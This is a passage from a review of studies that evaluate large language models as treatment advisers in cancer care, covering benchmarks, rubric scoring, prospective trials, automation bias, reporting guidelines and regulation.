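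That difference is weak evidence about the value of guideline text. Gemini had the guideline and MedGemma did not, but the two models also differed in size and training. Konzmann and colleagues' review includes a fairer comparison. A chatbot built on Claude 2, with breast cancer guidelines in its prompt, was 89 percent accurate, compared with 86 percent for Claude 2 alone. Three points is a modest improvement, though the reviewers call the gains from such additions substantial.

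### Comparing the board with the guideline too

In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, the relevant guidelines and 30 cases of pancreatic, stomach and colorectal cancer after surgery. An experienced surgical oncologist had worked out what the German guidelines recommended for each patient, so the study did not have to assume that the tumour board was right. The oncologist used the guidelines in force on the day the board met because two of them changed during the study, a problem that many retrospective studies ignore.

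The model's majority answer over three runs fully matched the guideline in 21 of 30 cases. The board's decisions also fully matched it in 21. Of the model's nine mismatches, four were minor, such as a different type of drug regimen, and five concerned the main treatment. With 30 patients, the true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 83 percent, so the equal totals do not show that the model and the board are equally good. The board may also have had good reasons, not mentioned in the case summary, to depart from the guideline.

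Both matched the guideline in 17 cases and both departed from it in five. Krollmann and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that some cases are difficult. That is plausible, but if the two sets of results had been unrelated, both would still have matched the guideline in about 15 cases, and chance could explain the difference between 15 and 17. The study also reports kappa values identical to the plain percentages, so they do not correct for chance as kappa should.

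The model's answers varied between runs even when it had the guideline. The researchers repeated the exercise with European and American guidelines, which gave 90 combinations of patient and guideline, and the three runs fully agreed in 61 of them. Taking a majority vote did not raise agreement with the German guidelines. Single answers matched in 67 of 90 runs (74 percent), and majority answers matched in 70 percent. A majority vote corrects only mistakes that the model makes in a minority of runs.

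By the time the study appeared in November 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, released in April. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and eight other models in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*.

### Mentioning the right step without choosing it

The benchmark contains 2,005 decision points, 1,586 from the American NCCN guidelines and 419 from published reports of patients with colorectal cancer. A fixed computer program, not a language model, compared each answer with the expected one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on the guideline questions, answered 37.2 percent of them correctly. No model answered correctly at 845 of the decision points (42.1 percent).

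The combined figure mixes two different tests. For the case reports, the expected answer was whatever treatment the patient had received, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. A model could therefore fail by recommending standard care. For 35.7 percent of the guideline questions, no model gave the correct answer. The hardest questions were those in which the patient's care had to move to a different part of the guideline, as when breast cancer spreads to the brain. For 77 percent of these, no model gave the correct answer, compared with 22 percent of the questions about choosing between options at one point in a guideline.

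In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of items, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained the correct next step but the final answer did not. Zhang, Li and colleagues interpret these as failures to act on knowledge. Some probably were, and they would be worrying in a clinic because a doctor who read only the final answer would miss the better advice. But the mismatch often occurred when a model listed two or three permitted treatments and then asked for more information. Such a list may well include the expected treatment even if the model had not identified it as the best.

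The benchmark also rewards caution. The researchers count about 84 percent of the guideline questions as requiring a request for more information before acting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early in about 21 percent of the guideline questions, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other seven models. In Aachen, where the board usually chose a treatment, caution lowered the score instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the guideline questions but well behind GPT-5.4 in Aachen. Its tendency to ask for more information may have contributed to both results.

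Two oncologists agreed with 93 percent of the scoring program's verdicts in a sample, although they could see each verdict before giving their own. Two other oncologists checked the expected answers to 80 of the unsolved questions and agreed that only two were wrong, so errors in the answer key explain little of the result. The 42 percent figure applies to models released up to April 2026 and is not necessarily a permanent limit. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lower on the guideline questions than its predecessor (15.8 percent versus 23.0 percent), so a hospital would need to test each new version.

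### Scoring a plan piece by piece

Concordance usually gives one verdict on a whole plan. Researchers can instead write a list of criteria for each patient, known as a rubric, and check the answer against each criterion. de Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, did this for 72 patients at a private clinic in Brazil, with 1,147 criteria in all. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score for one patient is

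points earned ÷ the maximum number of positive points

For the invented 66-year-old, a rubric might give 8 points for recommending surgery, 7 for testing her heart before chemotherapy and 5 for hormone treatment, and subtract 9 for recommending a drug that damages the heart. An answer that recommends surgery, hormone treatment and the harmful drug would score (8 + 5 − 9) ÷ 20, or 0.2. A study that recorded only the first treatment would count this answer as a full match if her board had also chosen surgery.

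The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.594. It could search the web and medical literature, create additional agents for parts of the task and pass the draft to a fact checker. Such tools did not help every model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse with search than without it. An earlier study of gynaecological cancers, cited by Konzmann and colleagues, had more encouraging results. A team of DeepSeek-R1 agents, each playing a different specialist, reached 98 percent accuracy, compared with about 88 percent for a single agent.

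An oncologist then checked every claim in ten answers from another of the top systems and found 75 errors. These included 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations, 12 missing ones and two references to documents that do not exist. In another 17 places the advice was right but the stated reason was wrong. The review took 15 hours and 45 minutes, or about 95 minutes per patient. Palzer and colleagues put the length of an entire tumour board meeting at 60 to 90 minutes. A doctor in a clinic would check less thoroughly and so miss some of the errors.

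The scores depend heavily on who wrote the criteria. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote them after being given the decision of the patient's oncologist, while the tested systems were given only the case summary. The criteria therefore partly reward agreement with one clinic's doctors, as concordance does. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also among the models tested, so its criteria could have favoured answers that resembled its own. De Almeida and colleagues, who work for the Brazilian company Spesia, acknowledge that they have not compared these criteria with any written by physicians.

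### Errors and omissions along the course of care

In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues published a larger rubric study, *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*. They tested 30 models on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which begins behind the nose. They divided each patient's care into up to six phases, from the first tests to follow-up, and in each phase showed the models only what doctors knew at the time. The 17,688 rubric criteria covered the decision, use of the evidence, assessment of the patient's current state, unsupported claims and safety.

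Decision quality varied greatly between phases. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models scored between 57 and 95 for diagnosis but only between 9 and 56 for staging. For treatment, they scored between 32 and 94, with GPT-5.1 scoring highest. An overall average would not show that a model recommends treatment well but often gets the stage wrong.

The criteria also distinguish wrong decisions from missing ones. In staging, 48.2 percent of the decision criteria ended in an error and 3.1 percent in an omission. For the initial tests, 0.3 percent ended in an error and 33.4 percent in an omission, such as not screening for hepatitis B or not checking the patient's hearing before treatment. In the treatment phase, omissions were six times as common as errors. The two faults need different remedies, because a checklist may catch a missing test but won't correct an error about how far the tumour has spread.

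The researchers also changed the question while keeping the patient and the criteria the same. A broad, open question made decisions worse in all 30 models, by a median of 10.5 points. A detailed request that listed what the answer should contain, much like a checklist, improved decisions in 28 models, but the median gain across all 30 was only 2.2 points. It also led 28 models to make more claims that the record did not support. In one example, the longer answer stated that the patient had an inflamed gullet, which nobody had confirmed, and advised interrupting radiotherapy. A published score therefore applies to one way of asking, and a doctor who types a short question should expect worse decisions.

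There were too many criteria to score by hand for 30 models, so another language model did most of the marking. In a sample of 108 answers, it agreed with an expert on 80 percent of marks, while pairs of experts agreed with each other on 84 percent. Both kinds of agreement were lowest on the patient's current state, where the experts agreed on only 69 percent of marks.

Both rubric studies scored only the models, so they cannot show whether a tumour board would have done better on the same criteria. A study could test this by having independent specialists write the criteria before seeing any recommendation, then score the board's plan and the model's plan without knowing which was which. The model would then get credit for a sound recommendation that the board had not considered, and the board's plan would lose points if it had forgotten a test.

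## 2024 to 2026: language models in clinical use and their first prospective tests

Most studies comparing language models with tumour boards used past cases, where doctors had treated the patients without seeing the models' advice. Meanwhile, many oncologists had started asking language models questions at work. Researchers have only recently begun to test what happens when doctors use the models, mostly outside oncology.

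### Tools already in use

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) launched its Guidelines Assistant in May 2025. ASCO and Google Cloud built it using Google's Gemini models (Google Cloud, 2025). A doctor types a question and receives an answer drawn only from ASCO's guidelines, with the supporting sentences highlighted in the original document. If the guidelines don't cover the question, the Assistant is supposed to reply that it has no answer.

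In The ASCO Post's *How the AI-Powered ASCO® Guidelines Assistant Is Improving Clinical Decision-Making*, ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, says the Assistant is not meant to be a clinical support tool. But if the doctor of the invented 66-year-old asks it which chemotherapy ASCO recommends for a patient with a weak heart, the answer may influence her treatment much as OncoDoc's would. The only evaluation Hudis mentions is feedback from users, some of whom soon pointed out inadequate answers.

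OpenEvidence, a free service for clinicians, searches the medical literature and writes an answer with citations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that 1.12 million US clinicians were using it in September 2026. By then the company had added NCCN and ASCO guidelines and was adding OncoKB, Memorial Sloan Kettering's database of genetic changes in tumours that may guide treatment. The president of the Society of Surgical Oncology said many of the society's members already used OpenEvidence in practice. OpenEvidence says its NCCN content went through the NCCN's quality-assurance process, but its announcement gives no error rate.

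Outside evaluations of OpenEvidence cover mostly general medicine. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 peer-reviewed studies up to January 2026. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries looked up ten common conditions and rated about 88 percent of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. These clinicians also wrote the paper, and their ratings do not measure whether an answer would have changed a patient's treatment.

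Researchers also disagree about whether specialised services are better than general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a disputed study in which leading general models outperformed OpenEvidence. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that four widely used clinical tools did better than general models. Its test cases came from primary care doctors' written requests for specialist advice and covered ten specialties, including blood disorders but not oncology. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

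Other tools prepare information for doctors. Microsoft offers a group of AI agents that turn a patient's records into a timeline or a draft summary for the tumour board. Stanford and Johns Hopkins are among the centres exploring it, and Stanford's doctors already use model-written summaries in their meetings. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* describes a test of the tool on past records at the Mayo Clinic. Oxford's oncology department has built three agents that summarise the record, determine the stage and draft a treatment plan. Microsoft's *Agentic AI in action* announced a pilot for early 2026. Use in live care would follow only if the pilot succeeded.

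A wrong summary may be more dangerous than a wrong recommendation, because board members meet to debate recommendations but may not check a summary against the patient's record.

*The Daily Dose* (2026) describes a tool that summarises patients' records for radiotherapy staff and looks for clinical trials the patients could join. Its developers surveyed clinicians after one month of routine use. Some felt better prepared, particularly when covering for a colleague. Respondents also complained about occasional inaccuracies and poor trial matches, but the survey could not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

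### From silent tests to a live tumour board

In a silent trial, a system produces advice on current cases but the doctors don't see it. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* describes a one-month silent trial of HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers. HemaGuide processed each case the day before the tumor board met, and it matched the board's decision in 53 of 64 cases (83 percent). The true rate could plausibly be from 72 to 90 percent.

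HemaGuide ran before the meeting, so the board's decision cannot have leaked into the notes, and the study avoids the timing problem of retrospective comparisons. But the researchers excluded 28 of the 92 consecutive cases, and the result still measures only agreement with the board.

Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, showed models' advice to a working tumour board in Mainz, Germany. They used two small models, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, which ran on an ordinary laptop so that patient data stayed in the hospital. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual, made its decision, and then read both models' recommendations. The ethics committee allowed the board to revise its decision only if a model's recommendation included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

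The board changed one recommendation, adding a follow-up examination after Gemma flagged an uninvestigated second abnormality on a staging scan. The value of that change depends on what the examination found, and a person using a checklist might also have noticed the omission.

Gemma matched the board's decision on whether to aim for a cure in 16 of the 17 cases (94 percent), and gpt-oss-20b matched it in 10 (59 percent). In the other seven, gpt-oss-20b gave no clear recommendation and called for more examinations. The board aimed for a cure in 15 cases, so always answering "curative" would have matched its decision 88 percent of the time. The models matched the board less often on the treatment itself, with Gemma's first choice fully matching the board's for six patients and gpt-oss-20b's for seven.

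Board members considered Gemma's advice potentially hazardous in 27 percent of 93 ratings and gpt-oss-20b's in 17 percent of 83. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated several ratings of the same patient as independent. In some cases the models mistook a biopsy for surgery to remove the tumour or ignored earlier radiotherapy. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to what a hospital could expect from a better model.

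A study of 17 patients can show that the procedure is practical. Preparing a case took about 15 minutes, including the file check that a doctor does anyway, and the board needed only a few more minutes to discuss the advice. Such a study can also uncover unexpected kinds of error, but it can't measure how often they happen. A dangerous mistake that affects one patient in 20 has a 42 percent chance of not appearing among 17 patients (0.95¹⁷ = 0.42). The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of recommendations that the board changed runs from almost 0 to 29 percent.

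The board had made its decision before it read the model's advice, so the one change was clearly due to the model. But the study cannot show what the board would have done if it had read the advice first. Buhr and colleagues estimate that a future study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations. They based this estimate on the statistical test they had used to compare the two models, so it seems to apply to a study of which model helps more.

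### Doctors with and without a model

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned oncologists to choose treatments with or without a language model. The closest evidence comes from other specialties.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, even though it performed well alone, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A later trial tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care instead of diagnosing them and found a modest improvement.

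The NOHARM study included a similar experiment with a newer model. Each of 101 US doctors wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were modestly better when they had access to AI, but the leading models alone scored higher than the doctors did with help. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 had often suggested appropriate steps that the doctor then left out. If the doctors had added every suggestion to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' actual plans or the model's. Part of the gap between doctors and models may come from the scoring, which penalised doctors for omitting steps they considered too obvious to write down.

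The benefit also depends on who receives the advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a stroke study, less experienced non-specialists made the right treatment decision 60 percent of the time without support and 85 percent with it. Expert specialists improved little, as was the case for breast cancer specialists using Watson.

None of these experiments affected a real patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster randomised trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The investigators assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of a primary care doctor, to use an electronic record with or without GPT-4o. The model read the notes as the officer typed and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with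 its advice, so officers did not have to remember to open it.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with the model and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the model, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

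The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. The two groups were distributed unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 585 patients to the control group but only 90 to the other. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore sensible, although a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and conclude that any benefit is probably modest. However, 13 fewer would be a large improvement, because the baseline was only about 20 failures per 1,000 patients.

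Process outcomes did improve. Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 consultations rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had the model. However, officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so part of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better care. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents per patient, and the model cost 4 cents. The trial found no sign of harm, but it was too small to detect rare harms. According to simulations the investigators cite, detecting a modest change in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

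These results are only indirect evidence for oncology. Two weeks is long enough to see whether an infection clears but not whether a cancer returns, and a tumour board has much more expertise than a clinical officer working alone.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores only in those three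 cases, scores in them fell by about 28 points.

Automation bias may not explain all of that loss, because the comparison group received correct advice. The difference therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of useful advice. A third group given no advice would have separated the two. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in an experiment with 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice.

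Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
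|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a language model, and 12 errors in 40 cases is a high rate. Doctors who saw that many errors in practice might soon stop trusting the product, but they have less reason to check a product that is rarely wrong.

A hospital has to weigh these losses against the gains from correct advice. In an invented example, doctors are right 75 percent of the time alone, 90 percent with correct advice and 45 percent with wrong advice. If the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, their accuracy with it is

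90 − 45*e* percent

If the model were wrong in 10 percent of cases, the doctors would be right 85.5 percent of the time, which is better than working alone. If it were wrong in a third of cases, they would be right as often as they are alone. Even if the average improved, some patients would receive worse care than without the model.

Doctors in ordinary practice may defer less to a model than those in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's output from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying it, but also that it had no detectable influence on their decisions, good or bad. In Kenya, officers ignored the model's advice in 23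 percent of 1,000 reviewed red alerts, although experts considered only 4 percent of the advice unsafe or inappropriate. Training doctors to be more sceptical could therefore make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to ignore good advice.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

CONSORT-AI (2020), one of three guidelines on what researchers should disclose about studies like these, extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. Investigators who follow it report which version of the system they used, how they handled the input data, what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions and how they analysed errors. Agweyu and colleagues followed it and reported the GPT-4o release and settings they used.

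DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the reporting of small, early studies in live care, like the one in Mainz. Its items include how people used the system, whether they followed its advice, what errors and harms occurred and whether anyone changed the system during the study. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is specific to language models, and its items include the exact model, the prompts and how people judged the output. The tumour board comparisons often left out such details. Complete reporting lets readers see a study's weaknesses but doesn't correct them.

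Regulators decide whether a company may sell the software. In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images, and must let the professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. A tool that displays the guideline text behind its answer has a better claim to the exemption than one that gives only the answer.

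The European Union generally treats software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, and most such products need an assessment by an independent body. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, phases in additional duties for many of these products, including risk management and human oversight. Both sets of rules depend heavily on the purpose the manufacturer states, so a general chatbot that nobody sells for medical use may fall outside the device rules even if doctors consult it about patients.

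The American exemption relies on doctors being able to check the advice, but doctors who can check it may not do so. Doctors in the Pakistani trial were free to use other resources and still did worse when given flawed advice. Checking can also take more time than doctors have in clinic, as it did for the breast cancer plans in the study by de Almeida and colleagues. They concluded that even the best systems were not ready for unsupervised use.

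### Can trials keep up with new models?

The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025 and was published in June 2026. By then, much stronger models had replaced GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer versions to do better. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the service of the same name, reports that when the reviewers repeated a question about cervical screening a month later, the service's answer included ten new references.

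Wu and colleagues argue that manual review is too slow for this pace and propose continuous automated testing. NOHARM has a public leaderboard on which new systems are tested on the same cases. The researchers keep some of the cases private, so a model that has memorised the published answers would do well on the published cases but badly on the private ones. They confirmed this by training two models on the published cases.

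A benchmark can replace a retrospective comparison but not a trial, because it does not include the doctor. In the NOHARM experiment, much of the model's good advice was missing from the doctor's plan, so a better model would not necessarily have improved the plans as much. How doctors respond to advice probably also changes more slowly than the models do, so a trial of an old model keeps some value.

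Monitoring after release could find rare harms that no affordable trial would detect. OpenEvidence receives about 40 million queries a month from US clinicians, and the company could use them to see how answers change after an update. But the queries do not show what happened to the patients. Even if hospitals linked the queries to medical records, comparing outcomes before and after an update would make it hard to separate the update's effect from other changes over the same period.

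Staged introduction is a compromise between waiting for a trial and releasing a product to everyone. OpenEvidence has limited its most advanced model, Darwin, to approved partners, and plans to move the model's abilities into its public service as it validates the safeguards. The company judges those safeguards itself. A hospital could run its own staged introduction, starting with a silent test and then, as in Mainz, showing the advice to its tumour board only after the board has decided.

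If both steps go well, a group of hospitals could introduce the tool at randomly assigned times, as the University of Pennsylvania did with its prompts about serious illness. The supplier could keep updating the model during the trial if the investigators recorded the version used for each patient. The result would then apply to a tool that is still being updated rather than to a version no longer sold. However, the average result might not reveal that one update had made the advice worse, so the hospitals would need to repeat the silent test before accepting each new version.
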